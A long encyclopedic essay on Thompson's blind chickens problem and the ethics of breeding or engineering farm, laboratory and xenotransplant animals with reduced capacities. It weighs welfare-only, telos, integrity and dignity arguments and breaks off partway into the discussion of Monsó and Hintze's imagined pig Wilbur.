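# Thompson's blind chickens problem and the ethics of animal disenhancement

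## The blind hens and the problem Thompson drew from them

The blind chickens problem is a puzzle in animal ethics about whether it would be an improvement to breed farm animals without some normal ability if lacking it spared them suffering. The puzzle is based on a real case. Laying hens in cages and large flocks peck one another, sometimes to death. Hens of one naturally blind strain appeared not to do this, and a breeder could in principle stock egg farms with them. If the blind birds suffer less than sighted birds would in the same sheds, breeding them seems kind, yet most people who hear the proposal recoil from it. The philosopher Paul B. Thompson, who made the problem well known, looked for good reasons for that reaction and found few.

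*Staying Good While Playing God* (Sandøe, Nielsen and colleagues, 1999) describes feather pecking as a hen pecking at another bird's plumage. Losing feathers hurts, and a bird with bare patches loses heat and eats more to make up for it. Wounds attract more pecks from other hens, and the pecking can develop into cannibalism. Farmers usually respond by having the beaks of day-old chicks trimmed. Workers may remove just the tip or much more, and the US Department of Agriculture's *Poultry Breeds* puts the amount at a third to a half of the beak. Trimming makes the pecking less damaging but, according to *Mutilating Procedures, Management Practices, and Housing Conditions* (2017), no less frequent. Severe pecking can also break out among hens in barns and free-range flocks, even though they have more space and better facilities than caged hens.

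The blind hens carry a recessive mutation that arose by accident. In 1985, Ali and Cheng compared them with sighted hens and reported that the blind birds showed no feather pecking, cannibalism or other obvious welfare problem. They thought such hens could have a place in egg production. Collins, Forkman and colleagues (2011), in *Investigating the importance of vision in poultry*, later concluded that blindness probably does compromise the welfare of chicks. When Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues (2014) reviewed the history of the idea of using blind hens in egg production, in *The Blind Hens' Challenge*, no commercial breeder had taken it up. They judged that its main influence had been on discussions in ethics.

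### From a breeding paper to the radio

Those discussions began with the 1999 paper, in which Sandøe and colleagues asked what goals farm animal breeders ought to have. They thanked two colleagues, Stine Christiansen and Singh Sanotra, for suggesting the example of the blind hens. Their starting point was classical utilitarianism, on which a breeder should aim for the greatest sum of pleasure minus suffering, counting humans and animals alike. For most breeding decisions, they expected people with quite different moral views to accept what a utilitarian would recommend, but they expected disagreement in two cases. In the first, cheap production brings many more animals into existence, each with a poorer life. In the second, a breeder makes animals better off by changing the animals and leaves a poor environment as it is. They used the blind hens to test intuitions about the second case.

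They granted that blindness may cost a hen some pleasures. But if the blind birds do not suffer in any other way, they wrote, then by utilitarian standards those birds live better lives than sighted ones. They then declined to follow the argument where it led. Their own proposal was a utilitarianism with side-constraints, one of which forbids breeders to deprive animals of natural abilities such as sight. They offered this as a partial reconciliation between opposed views and admitted that nobody has a clear definition of a significant change in an animal's nature. (Sandøe, with a different set of co-authors, was much less friendly to constraints of this kind in 2014.)

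Thompson, then at Purdue University, brought the case to a wider public on 4 December 2001, when the American radio programme *Morning Edition* included his remarks in a report on a National Academy of Sciences meeting about genetically modified animals. He explained that the strain had arisen by accident, not through biotechnology. Because blind chickens "don't mind being crowded together so much as normal chickens do", he said, someone might propose switching to them to address the welfare problems of crowding. He argued that anyone who thinks the welfare of the individual animal is what matters should consider this the more humane course, yet almost everybody you ask "thinks this is an absolutely horrendous thing to do". Thompson's undated lecture slides, *Are Blind Chickens the Answer?*, reproduce the remarks in full.

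Thompson's factual claim was less precise than the one in the 1999 paper. Sandøe and colleagues had written about pecking and the injuries it causes, which an observer can count, but it is harder to establish whether a hen minds being crowded.

The broadcast also drew the kind of reaction Thompson was describing. *Cloned Chickens, Facially Disfigured Chicks, & Blinded Hens*, a notice from United Poultry Concerns, an American group that campaigns for domestic fowl, treated his conundrum as an endorsement. The group complained that the programme had not mentioned his post as director of a Purdue centre for food animal productivity and well-being, and that he had not called for hens to have more space. David Cantor's (2001) *UPC Letter Re: NPR Story on Birds Genetically Modified for Blindness*, sent to the programme on the group's behalf on 18 December, said that blinding hens would "compound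 the cruelty of their captivity". Cantor thought the egg industry was proposing to manipulate hens' genes to make them all blind, whereas Thompson had spoken of a strain that arose by accident. Thompson's slides twice include the retort he evidently expected from the public, "You advocate blinding chickens!?!", beside a warning that the case in favour would be very hard to explain to outsiders.

### Bodies, minds and natures

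On the same slides Thompson uses "blind chickens" to cover any use of genetics to relieve the stress of intensive housing, whether it reduces an animal's senses, eliminates a drive or alters behaviour typical of the species. He suggests that the problem may also extend to selecting animals for calm temperament and possibly even to correcting a genetic disease. Breeders have long selected for temperament without much protest, so most people who object to blind hens would not want their objection to condemn the breeding of placid cattle as well.

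Thompson divides animal welfare into three parts. Animal bodies covers death, disease and physiological stress, animal minds covers pain, discomfort and psychological stress, and animal natures covers movement and the ability to behave in ways typical of the species. Ordinary welfare reforms tend to improve all three together. A hen with fewer wounds is in less pain, and if the reform also gives her somewhere to scratch and perch, she can do more of what hens do. If the early report on the strain is right, blindness improves welfare for bodies and minds, because a blind flock has fewer wounds and deaths and its birds escape the pain of plucked feathers and trimmed beaks. But it reduces welfare for natures, because a hen that cannot see has lost an ability that normal hens have, along with any behaviour that depends on it.

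How much that loss counts depends on why natures were on the list, and Thompson sets out a thesis and an antithesis on this question. According to the thesis, a need to move about or to act on a drive matters only so far as the individual animal experiences it. Having the need adds nothing to welfare unless it helps the animal cope with its surroundings. According to the antithesis, species-typical drives and abilities are a fundamental part of an animal's nature, and an animal without them is worse off than others of its species that have them. The blind hen's poor score under natures is therefore a loss in itself only on the antithesis, which counts it even if she never feels it. On the thesis, she may still be worse off under minds.

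The thesis fits most easily with hedonism, the view that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasant rather than unpleasant experience. When hedonism is combined with the claim that all that matters in our dealings with animals is how well or badly the lives of those affected go, it becomes what Sandøe and colleagues in 2014 called a "welfare-only" view. Examples include utilitarianism and a rule that every animal must reach some minimum level of welfare.

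The other side appeals to telos, a Greek term for the set of needs, drives and abilities that makes an animal the kind of animal it is. The veterinary scientist John Webster describes it as "the pigness of a pig". People appeal to telos for different reasons. Some think that frustrating an animal's nature makes the animal miserable, and a hedonist can agree with them. Perfectionists make the stronger claim that exercising the abilities of one's kind is good in itself, apart from any pleasure it brings. Thompson's antithesis is a perfectionist claim because it describes the animal as worse off. Integrity is a separate idea, meaning the wholeness of an animal and its species-typical nature. Its defenders hold that we should respect that wholeness even when the animal would feel no loss, so they can concede that the blind hen is better off and still object to breeding her.

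Among rights theorists, Tom Regan ascribed rights to any animal that is the "subject of a life", meaning one with a fairly sophisticated mental life, and Gary Francione to any animal that can feel. Having rights means, among other things, that others may not treat the animal merely as a means to their ends. On such a view, industrial egg farming is already wrong. It is much less clear that a rights theorist has a further objection to using blind hens, since a hen bred blind never had sight for a breeder to take away.

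### Why a nanotechnology journal published the problem

Thompson (2008) gave the fullest statement of the problem in *The Opposite of Human Enhancement*, published that November in *NanoEthics*, a journal about the ethics of nanotechnology. At the time there was a lively debate about whether it would be good to use nanotechnology to raise human mental abilities. Thompson pointed out that the same techniques might reduce or eliminate such abilities in other vertebrates, and that a surprisingly large literature already existed on doing this to relieve suffering in laboratories and on farms. *No Pain, No Gain?* (2019), which defends disenhancing research animals, credits Thompson with coining the term *disenhancement*. In this report it means producing animals that lack a capacity normal for their species, so that they suffer less in the conditions in which they live.

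Producing the blind hens required only ordinary breeding. Thompson used them to represent more ambitious proposals, which he thought worth arguing about well before anyone could name the technique that would bring them about. He described the puzzle as logically independent of the debate over enhancement and of claims about what makes human beings distinctive.

Thompson distinguished two ways to get an animal product without the suffering. In the first, Dumb Down, researchers start with a whole animal, find the genetic or neurological basis of some capacity and disable it, perhaps by genetic engineering or a nano-mechanical intervention in the nervous system. Schultz-Bergin (2014), in *Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement*, also counts selective breeding, which is why the blind hens are a case of Dumb Down. In the second, Build Up, researchers start with cells and grow a system that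 yields the product but never has a brain or nervous system. Cultured meat is the standard example. Schultz-Bergin observes that Build Up causes some revulsion, but that Dumb Down seriously troubles people.

Survey evidence supports that difference. Ryan and Weary (2023), in *Public attitudes toward the use of technology*, asked 747 people in the United States and Canada to rate one of three proposals on a scale from 1 (very wrong to do) to 7 (very right to do). Cultured meat averaged 3.7, blind chickens 2.5, and farm animals engineered to have no feelings 2.6. Neither cultured meat nor an animal without feelings can suffer, so if people cared only about suffering, the two should have scored about the same. Ryan and Weary suggest that respondents may also have minded the loss of pleasure, or that a creature with a recognisable body draws more moral concern than a cell culture does, but they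 did not test either explanation.

### The conundrum

Thompson's complaint in 2008 was that the two sides of the debate were badly matched. Well-structured arguments for disenhancement were available from mainstream theories of what we owe to animals. A hedonistic utilitarian wants less suffering, and disenhancement might supply it. Bernard Rollin, the philosopher who did most to bring telos into animal ethics, asked only that genetically engineered animals be no worse off, in terms of suffering, than their parent stock. Against these arguments stood an intuition that they did not dislodge, and the attempts to turn that intuition into a doctrine were, in Thompson's words, "plagued by logical fallacies and question begging assertions". The difficulty comes down to three claims, each of which looks reasonable taken alone:

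1. Other things being equal, it is better if farm animals suffer less.
2. Blind hens suffer less than sighted hens in the same housing.
3. It is wrong to breed blind hens.

As stated, these claims do not strictly contradict one another. Sandøe and colleagues noted in 2014 that a practice can be better than the current one and still be the wrong choice, because something better than either is available. The claims conflict only if the third says that blind hens would be no improvement at all on current egg production. Many people's revulsion probably includes that thought, but it is easy to slide from "this is wrong" to "this is no better than what we do already", which is a different judgement.

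When Thompson said that almost everybody finds the idea horrendous, he was describing people who, he supposed, had accepted that the hens would be better off. Ryan and Weary told their respondents that blind chickens are less likely to engage in harmful pecking and would not need their beaks trimmed, but only 8.6 per cent of those who read about the blind chickens thought the animals would benefit. Some respondents may also have pictured a farmer blinding sighted birds; Ryan and Weary had tried to rule out that reading but could not be sure they had succeeded. Someone who doubts that the hens would benefit can reject the proposal and still believe that only welfare matters. The survey therefore confirms that people dislike the idea, but it is weaker evidence for the reaction the puzzle requires, which is that they would still dislike it if they were convinced the hens were better off.

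The comparison throughout is with egg farming as it now exists. Sandøe and colleagues take intensive egg production as given and ask whether bringing in blind hens would make it morally better or worse. They say that they are not discussing whether anyone may keep hens this way. Thompson was similarly concerned with the suffering of "actual, living and breathing animals", a phrase Ryan and Weary quote from his 2008 paper. Many of Ryan and Weary's respondents would not accept that starting point. One wrote that either approach is wrong, and several said that farmers should simply stop housing chickens so closely. They may well be right about egg farming, but a person can think the whole industry should close and still have a view on whether, while it stays open, a shed of blind hens would be better or worse than a shed of sighted ones.

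## The view that only welfare matters

On a welfare-only view, the blind hens' shed is the better of the two if they suffer less and lose no comparable pleasure. This assumes that blindness can be bad for a hen only by changing how its life feels. *Painless Meat and Anthropomorphic Objections* (2009), a philosopher's blog post about livestock that feel no pain, argues for a similar view in response to the worry that such animals would injure themselves. An injury matters to a person partly because it can wreck their projects, but the post argues that the well-being of simpler animals is most plausibly just a matter of how life feels, so it is unclear why an injury should matter to an animal that never feels it. If so, it is a mistake to think of a blind hen as one would a person who has lost their sight, because the hen has no plans that blindness could disrupt.

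Shriver and McConnachie (2018), in *Genetically Modifying Livestock for Improved Welfare*, defend the same claim with a forced choice. Suppose we must bring one of two animals into existence. One lacks a capacity normal for its kind but will have more good experience than bad. The other is unmodified and will have more bad experience than good. They argue that anyone who gives integrity some weight against welfare must sometimes choose the second animal, which they find unacceptable. They appeal to the Resonance Constraint, the principle that nothing is good for an individual unless it connects in some way with what that individual could find attractive. A pig has no concept of integrity and cannot care whether it has any, so on this principle integrity is not good for the pig.

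The forced choice is less decisive than it looks. A defender of integrity could hold that nobody should create a life with more suffering than pleasure, and that integrity matters only when choosing among lives with more pleasure than suffering. But the defender would then concede a lot, because suffering would override integrity whenever the suffering was bad enough, and supporters of disenhancement have the worst farms in mind.

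### Webster's argument

John Webster used the blind hens in 2011 to argue that utilitarianism is not enough, even for animals. He set them beside a second imagined case, pigs engineered to lose perception and awareness, and said that a strict utilitarian could defend both. Sandøe and colleagues spell out his reasoning about the hens in four steps:

1. If a welfare-only view is correct, we should accept any change to farm animals that raises their welfare as better than current practice.
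2. Breeding and using blind hens would raise the welfare of laying hens.
3. We should not accept breeding and using blind hens as better than current practice.
4. So we should reject welfare-only views.

They accept the first premise, which only states what a welfare-only view implies, but insist on reading "better" narrowly. Their example is the enriched cage, which gives hens perches, a nest and somewhere to dust-bathe, and has fewer deaths than most cage-free systems. Someone can think this is the least bad system available now and still oppose building more, in the hope of a free-range system with equally few deaths. A utilitarian can take the same view of blind hens if breeding them would get in the way of something better.

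Sandøe and colleagues grant the second premise for the sake of argument and later dispute it with evidence from blind flocks. If it is false, a utilitarian has no reason to want blind hens. Webster's supporters could answer that the utilitarian avoids the problem only by luck, because some other disenhancement will surely work. Sandøe and colleagues admit that the theoretical challenge would remain.

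The remaining premise, the third, is the moral one. The support offered for it is Thompson's observation that most people think it wrong to breed and use blind hens. Sandøe and colleagues reply that a fact about what people think cannot by itself justify a moral premise. Besides, people may think blind hens are the wrong solution without denying that they would be an improvement.

The belief that suffering is bad also rests, in the end, on a judgement that people find they cannot give up, so the demand for a justification may seem unfair. But someone who says that suffering is bad can point to the animal it is bad for. Sandøe and colleagues complain that the writers who invoke telos or integrity against blind hens never explain how producing an animal in a certain way can matter morally when it matters neither to that animal nor to anyone else. Since refusing a disenhancement that works means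 more suffering, they put the burden of proof on the person who refuses. This argument does not refute Webster, who might be able to meet that burden, but it does show that the case of the blind hens is not enough by itself to refute utilitarianism.

### Everyday distrust and critical reflection

Those who think only welfare matters still have to explain the revulsion, and Sandøe and colleagues do so using R. M. Hare's distinction between two levels of moral thinking. In everyday life we rely on intuitions and settled norms, because we rarely have the time or information to work out consequences. At the critical level we ask whether the underlying principles justify those norms.

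At the everyday level, it makes sense to distrust proposals to use blind hens. Quick technical fixes for complicated biological problems usually fail, and being blind probably makes a chicken's life harder. Someone with a firm aversion to such proposals will be right more often than someone who judges each one on its promoter's assurances. But the critical level concerns a hypothetical case in which the animals really are better off and no better option is open. The reasons for distrust then no longer apply, though the feeling may persist. On this account, a utilitarian can endorse the revulsion as a guide to real proposals and still find no objection in principle.

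Shriver and McConnachie are more critical of the same feeling. They cite experiments in which people hypnotized to feel disgust at particular words judged actions more severely when the descriptions contained those words. They also doubt our ability to imagine lives unlike our own. Blind people and people with severe spinal injuries report being much happier than outsiders expect, so until someone has studied blind hens, there is little reason to trust the assumption that they must be worse off.

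The two explanations are hard to reconcile. Hare's distinction allows the everyday suspicion to be a sensible estimate that blindness will harm the hen, while Shriver and McConnachie treat that estimate as the sort of untested guess people usually get wrong. An experiment in which disgust makes moral judgements harsher does not show that every judgement made in disgust is mistaken. Both explanations support judging the hens' welfare by observation.

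### Feelings, desires and desires removed in advance

So far welfare has meant pleasure and the absence of suffering. Some utilitarians define it instead as getting what one wants. For animals the two definitions usually differ little in practice, because, as Moen and Devolder (2022) point out in *Palliative Farming*, animals' desires presumably concern how things feel to them here and now. Disenhancement is an exception because it can determine in advance which desires an animal will have.

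A hen in a bare cage cannot satisfy her urge to dust-bathe, so a breeder who removed the urge would spare her frustration, which counts as an improvement on both versions of the view. In a barn with plenty of litter, however, a hen with the urge would bathe and enjoy it, so a hedonist counts the missing pleasure as a loss. On the preference version, Sandøe and colleagues argue, there appears to be no loss, because a hen without the urge has no unmet desire. They conclude that a preference view may permit more disenhancement than hedonism does, and may be less plausible for that reason.

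Their conclusion depends on how satisfied desires count in the preference view. If each one adds something to a life, the hen who never wants to bathe has a smaller total, so removing that desire is still a loss. There is no loss only if having no desire is as good as having one and satisfying it. A utilitarian who accepts that has no objection to breeding an animal that wants almost nothing.

### Rollin and the telos that can change

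Webster's talk of telos draws on Bernard Rollin, but Rollin sides against those who defend the sighted hen. In a passage from 1995 that Sandøe and colleagues quote, he writes that telos is "not sacred", but that "the interests that follow from it" are. He saw no moral problem in changing animals' natures if this would make them happier, unless the change harmed other animals, people or the environment. Moen and Devolder note that he even encouraged research into the genetics of stress, with the aim of breeding animals that would be less frustrated in cages.

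This follows because Rollin defined telos by the needs and interests whose fulfilment or thwarting matters to the animal. A farmer who knows a hen's telos knows what will make her miserable or content, but telos is not an ideal she ought to live up to. Rollin also saw an animal's nature as a snapshot of a continuing evolutionary process, in which people had taken part since domestication. For him, respecting telos means meeting the needs an animal actually has. Sandøe and colleagues infer that a hen bred blind has a different telos from a sighted hen, so breeding her shows no disrespect for it.

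The inference works only if the breeding removes the need along with the ability. If a blind hen still wants to stay close to her flock and cannot find it, her blindness thwarts one of her interests. Rollin's own test would then count against breeding her, but for the same reason a utilitarian would give.

Rollin's principle of "conservation of welfare" requires that engineered animals suffer no more than their parent stock. Blind hens meet this minimum if they suffer no more than sighted ones. Read literally, his 1995 wording doesn't cover pleasure, so a hen that suffered as much as her parents but enjoyed less would also meet it. In *Bad ethics, good ethics and the genetic engineering of animals in agriculture*, Rollin (1996) wrote more broadly that the animals should be no worse off than the parent stock would be without the engineering, and ideally better off. Milligan (2022), in *Animal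 Telos and Preference Adaptation*, allows that a pragmatic approach to welfare might extend to changing telos, but argues that Rollin's case for changing it leaves out some important harms.

In *Prioritizing the protection of welfare in gene-edited livestock*, Shriver (2020) wants governments to write a version of the rule into law. Without such a law, a producer who makes animals more profitable in ways that reduce their welfare will undercut everyone else, and the practice may be standard by the time customers notice. Fast-growing broiler chickens, the product of ordinary selective breeding, would already break the rule. Shriver does allow offsetting, in which a breeder pairs a harmful change with another that improves welfare at least as much. He lists a reduced capacity to suffer among the possible offsets, but warns that it would be hard to be certain the animals had benefited. If it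 worked, though, it could offset almost any other change, because an animal that cannot suffer would not suffer from that change.

### Taking the unpleasantness out of pain

The idea of livestock with a reduced capacity to suffer comes from an earlier proposal, *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock* (Shriver 2009). Shriver begins from the finding that pain has two dimensions, which depend on different parts of the brain. The sensory dimension covers where a pain is, how intense it is and whether it burns or throbs. The affective dimension is how much one minds it. Some patients with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region associated with the affective dimension, report that they still feel pain but no longer find it unpleasant. Patients on morphine say something similar. Shriver concludes that suffering lies in the affective dimension, and that an animal could lose that dimension while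 keeping the signal that makes it pull away from a hot surface.

Animals cannot report what they mind, so experimenters watch which places they avoid. Rats that receive painful prods in a dark chamber come to prefer a light one. After a lesion to the anterior cingulate, or a dose of morphine, they still withdraw the paw but no longer change their preference. Two lines of genetically altered mice suggested to Shriver that a breeder might achieve the same effect:

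- Mice without two enzymes, AC1 and AC8, reacted normally to heat, but licked their paws far less than usual in the hours after an injection of formalin, an irritant. When the researchers injected the anterior cingulate with a chemical that boosts the same signalling pathway, the licking returned.
- Mice without a peptide called P311 had normal sensitivity to heat and pressure, but did not learn to avoid a place where formalin had hurt them.

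The first result concerns only lasting pain, and Shriver accepts that some researchers doubt whether licking measures unpleasantness. The second comes from a better test, but that test partly measures learning, so animals that seem untroubled by it may also be slow to learn what will injure them. Neither result shows that fear, hunger or boredom would also disappear. Shriver was also writing about mammals, with cows and pigs as the first candidates, and an argument based on the anterior cingulate does not apply directly to hens.

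Shriver's case for trying anyway assumes that persuasion will not end factory farming and that people would accept meat from altered animals. Americans ate 190 pounds of meat each in 1975, the year Peter Singer published *Animal Liberation*, and 222 pounds in 2007. If both assumptions are right, Shriver argues, we ought to replace the present animals with ones that suffer less. He would prefer that people gave up factory-farmed meat or ate meat grown in culture instead. He tells believers in animal rights that, realistically, the animals' rights will be violated either way, and the choice is whether the animals also suffer.

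Shriver and McConnachie develop that reply with Tom Regan's "worse-off principle". Regan held that when we must override the rights of one group or another, we should spare the group that contains the individuals who would suffer the greater harm. Farms kill both kinds of animal, but unmodified animals also suffer more beforehand, so if we had to choose, we should farm the modified ones. Regan would not have accepted that we have to choose, so the principle can show only that someone who rejects both kinds of farm may still rank one as worse than the other.

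One objection is that animals without pain would lose pleasure as well. Shriver and McConnachie answer that people born unable to feel pain have no difficulty enjoying themselves. Susana Monsó and Sara Hintze have since argued that disenhancement harms farmed animals in ways its defenders overlook. Bob Fischer sided with Shriver in his 2020 chapter *In Defense of Neural Disenhancement to Promote Animal Welfare*.

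### What researchers have made

The animals engineered so far have been changed much less drastically. According to Shriver and McConnachie, by 2018 researchers had engineered dairy cattle without horns, which would spare calves a painful dehorning. Researchers had also engineered cattle that resist mastitis or tuberculosis and pigs that resist a serious respiratory and reproductive disease. Another group had produced chicken embryos with short, blunt beaks, a possible alternative to beak trimming. No commercial farm was yet using an animal engineered for better welfare.

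In 2019 scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration found that the hornless cattle carried bacterial DNA, which the editing had introduced by accident. The agency approved the disease-resistant pigs for food in April 2025. Neither animal raises Thompson's problem sharply, because a pig that resists a virus has lost no ability and some breeds of cattle are naturally hornless. Livestock with a reduced capacity to suffer were not available when Moen and Devolder surveyed the options in 2022. They suggested giving farm animals painkillers and sedatives in the meantime, as in palliative care, since a broiler chicken that lives less than six weeks has little time to suffer from dependence. A further advantage of drugs is that a farmer can adjust the dose or stop giving them.

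### Laboratory animals and organ donors

Katrien Devolder and Matthias Eggel apply Shriver's proposal to the roughly 12 million animals that scientists use each year in the European Union. EU law requires researchers to refine their procedures to minimise suffering, and to show that the expected benefits of an experiment outweigh the harm. In *No Pain, No Gain?* they argue that using animals with a reduced capacity to suffer would help researchers meet both requirements.

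The objection Devolder and Eggel take most seriously is that relieving pain can spoil an experiment. A researcher growing tumours in mice may withhold opioids because they could affect the tumours. Devolder and Eggel reply that untreated pain also distorts results, by causing stress and making animals eat less, and that a genetic change might interfere less than a drug. They accept that some studies, such as trials of painkillers, need animals that can feel pain. They also see it as an advantage that scientists would have less harm to justify. But this could also work against animals, because a committee might approve an experiment on altered mice that it would have refused on ordinary ones.

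Rodger, Hurst and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic Disenhancement and Xenotransplantation*, make a similar case for disenhancing pigs bred to supply organs to patients. Breeders already alter these pigs' genes so that human bodies will not reject the organs. To prevent infection, they keep the pigs indoors in pathogen-free units and take piglets from their mothers after a week. The pigs also undergo repeated blood tests and biopsies. In *Ethical and Societal Issues Occasioned by Xenotransplantation*, Rollin wrote that such pigs would be healthier than farm pigs but no better off overall, because their housing would do as little as farm housing to meet the needs that arise from their telos. Long-term painkillers might damage kidneys intended for transplant, so Rodger and colleagues propose disenhancement for whatever suffering better housing and care cannot remove. They concede that the case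 is weaker than for factory-farmed animals, which probably have worse lives.

They consider two ways of doing it. One would produce pigs with no higher brain function, which could not suffer. The other would alter particular responses, for instance by moderating a hormone involved in stress. They choose the second because an insentient pig would also have no good experiences or relationships. A hedonist can agree if the pig's life would contain more pleasure than suffering. If it would contain more suffering, a hedonist would prefer the pig that feels nothing, unless someone could give the sentient pig a better life.

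## The view that an animal's nature matters, and the objection from character

In *Brave New Birds*, Bovenkerk, Brom and Van Den Bergh (2002) asked whether anything would be wrong with getting our eggs from quasi-chickens, engineered lumps of living chicken flesh that do nothing but lay. Like the pig that feels nothing, a quasi-chicken cannot suffer, so if only welfare matters, nobody is wronged. Many people still feel that something would be wrong. Philosophers who want to defend that feeling have mostly appealed to the animal's integrity or dignity.

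### What integrity forbids

Schaefer and Savulescu (2014), in *The Ethics of Producing In Vitro Meat*, quote the definition of animal integrity from *Brave New Birds*. On this definition, an intervention violates an animal's integrity if it leaves the animal no longer whole or intact, changes the balance typical of its species, or leaves it unable to sustain itself in an environment suitable to its species. Bovenkerk (2020), in *Ethical perspectives on modifying animals*, gives the examples of a dog with a docked tail, which is no longer intact, and a Belgian Blue cow that cannot give birth naturally, which cannot sustain herself. A blind hen looks like another clear case, since she lacks an ability that chickens normally have and would not last long outdoors.

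But under this definition, an intervention "directed toward the animal's own good" does not count as a violation. Schaefer and Savulescu observe that this exception covers creating the quasi-chickens, because a main reason for making them is to prevent suffering. It seems to cover breeding the blind hens as well, if the reason is to spare them the pecking.

A defender of integrity could answer that blindness is for the good of the egg farm and helps the hen only because she has to live there. Bovenkerk says that docking a dog's tail for medical reasons does not violate its integrity but docking it for looks does, so the notion refers primarily to the intention behind the act. This rescues the objection, but it turns integrity into a judgement on the breeder, when it was supposed to be something about the animal. Suppose one breeder produces blind hens to stop the pecking and another produces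 identical hens because they eat less feed. Only the second violates their integrity, although nobody could tell the two flocks apart.

Beak trimming also complicates the comparison with present practice. If blind flocks need no trimming, the comparison is between a blind hen with a whole beak and a sighted hen with a trimmed one, and the definition gives no way to decide which is more intact.

De Vries (2006), in *Genetic engineering and the integrity of animals*, questioned whether the concept of integrity suits this debate and can support the objections people want to base on it. They had devised the concept for other purposes, then extended it from the individual animal to the genome and the species when genetic engineering arrived. Bovenkerk herself concedes that nobody has found a conclusive justification for appeals to integrity. She describes it as an image of how animals ought to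 be, modelled on the species as it would appear in nature, and asks why that should be the baseline. She still thinks a persistent intuition is a reason to keep looking for a justification, and notes that a Dutch government committee used integrity as one of its criteria for licensing the genetic modification of animals.

The demand for a justification may be biased. Verhoog (2007), in *The tension between common sense and scientific perception of animals*, argues that scientific experiments exclude the values that matter in our everyday perception of animals. That would explain why measurements of stress and mortality fail to detect a loss of wholeness. This is a fair objection to relying on such measurements alone, but it doesn't meet the burden of proof that Sandøe and colleagues place on defenders of integrity.

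Schaefer and Savulescu suspect that the intuition is plain disgust, of the kind people feel at rotting meat. That is plausible for a lump of flesh that lays eggs, but less so for the blind hens, which look much like other hens.

### Dignity

Gavrell Ortiz (2004), in *Beyond Welfare*, wanted to resist Rollin's view that changing an animal's telos is permissible, but thought that earlier attempts had failed. She rejected both the claim that reducing an animal's capacities always harms its welfare and the claim that it always violates its integrity. She proposes instead that respect for an animal's dignity gives us a reason not to engineer it in a way that stops it developing functions that members of its species can normally perform. This reason holds even if the animal's welfare would improve. Seeing is one of a chicken's normal functions, so there is a reason not to engineer blind hens. It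 would be odd if the reason did not also apply to slower methods of producing them.

The reason is defeasible, meaning that other reasons can outweigh it. This makes her view easier to accept than an outright ban, but leaves open how much suffering would outweigh it. Shriver and McConnachie read both Gavrell Ortiz and Bovenkerk and colleagues as holding that dignity or integrity can sometimes overrule welfare, rather than only break ties. Even so, someone could accept everything Gavrell Ortiz says about dignity and still conclude that the hens' suffering outweighs it in a badly pecked flock.

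### The species and the individual

Thompson thought that arguments from integrity confuse the species with the individual. A blind strain may fall short of what chickens normally are without any particular hen having suffered a loss. Sandøe and colleagues compare the blind hen with a neutered cat. The cat was once intact and a vet changed it, so it makes sense to say that it has lost something even if it never notices. But nobody changed the blind hen. She was blind from the start, which is why they say that her telos is a blind hen's.

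Schaefer and Savulescu allow that a wrong to the species itself might give some grounds for objecting to senseless chickens. In the case of the blind hens, such a wrong is hard to see, because sighted chickens would still exist in enormous numbers and the mutation arose without human intervention. Shriver and McConnachie point out that if we value species because they are a natural feature of the world, mutations seem to be natural features too.

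A perfectionist has a better reply, which is to judge how well off the hen is by the standard of her species. If a chick hatches with deformed legs, it would be strange to say that it is doing fine because it has the telos of a non-walking bird. But if inherited blindness gives a hen a new telos, it is not clear why an inherited deformity would not do the same, and it hardly seems to matter that a breeder chose the blindness. On the perfectionist view, a hen can be badly off without sight even if she never had it. This also answers Thompson, because the claim is about the hen herself and the species only supplies the standard.

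The perfectionist still has to explain why falling short of the standard is bad for a hen who doesn't feel it. For people, the perfectionist can appeal to what they would want if they understood what they were missing. A hen can't reflect in that way, so the perfectionist must say that sight is good for her regardless of anything she could ever care about. The cat example also supports perfectionism less than it first appears to. On a perfectionist view, neutering takes something crucial out of a cat's life, yet plenty of people who recoil from blind hens have their cats neutered without feeling that they have harmed them.

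Perfectionists must also decide which nature sets the standard. Sandøe and colleagues suggest that a perfectionist might look to the hen's ancestor, the jungle fowl. By that standard, modern laying hens already fall short, because breeders have largely removed broodiness, the urge to sit on eggs until they hatch, which is as central to a wild hen's life as anything she does. If the standard is the domestic hen as she is now, past breeding is excused, but so is any future change once it has lasted long enough. If farmers kept blind flocks for a few centuries, blindness would become normal for those hens.

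Selection for docility is the case most people want to defend. A defender of an animal's nature can reasonably distinguish it from breeding blind hens, because a placid cow can still take fright and run, though it takes more to frighten her, whereas a blind hen cannot see at all. Gavrell Ortiz's principle fits this distinction, since it concerns functions that fail to develop, not how readily the animal uses them. The distinction allows breeding for calm cattle but still counts against breeding broodiness out of hens. Some defenders would accept that. Bovenkerk says that objections of this sort often apply to ordinary selection as well as to genetic engineering, and she met all of them in her research on attitudes to pedigree dog breeding. If the objection covers ordinary selection too, blind hens are no longer a special case but part of a long history of breeding that most people have never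 objected to.

Schultz-Bergin (2017), in *The Dignity of Diminished Animals*, shares the intuition that diminishing animals is wrong but thinks that dignity cannot support it. His first complaint is that the dignity objection does not apply to some of the most troubling cases, the animal microencephalic lumps, which are similar to the quasi-chickens. Presumably a thing with no mind and no behaviour is not an animal whose dignity anyone could offend. An objection that covers blind hens but not lumps misses much of what people find disturbing.

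Drawing on evolutionary biology, he also argues that species norms are only a heuristic for judging welfare. If all we know about a hen is that she can't do something hens normally do, we should expect her to be faring badly. Disenhancement is designed to break the link between lacking a normal ability and faring badly, and there the heuristic "becomes a bias". Evolution lends this some support. Sight spread because animals that could see left more offspring, and that alone doesn't make seeing good for the animal that sees.

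A committed perfectionist will say that this assumes what it needs to prove, that the norms could matter only as a guide to welfare. But the heuristic account explains more, since it shows why we worry about the blind hen and not the placid cow without a theory of either animal's true nature. Schultz-Bergin ends by sketching what he calls a Historical Injustices Approach, which he hopes will vindicate the intuition without appealing to species norms. One such argument might be that the people who built the sheds in which sight became a liability owe hens better sheds, and that altering the hens is a poor way to meet that obligation.

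### Wilbur the contented pig

In *For their own good?*, Monsó and Hintze ask what an animal could no longer have in its life, rather than whether it matches its species. Their test case is Wilbur, an imaginary pig whom scientists have altered as an embryo so that he can never have an unpleasant feeling, such as pain, fear, anger, boredom, frustration or grief. To be fair to their opponents, Monsó and Hintze assume that he still detects injuries and learns to avoid what causes them. They also stipulate that the same pig would otherwise have had the normal range of feelings, so that the change has taken something from him.

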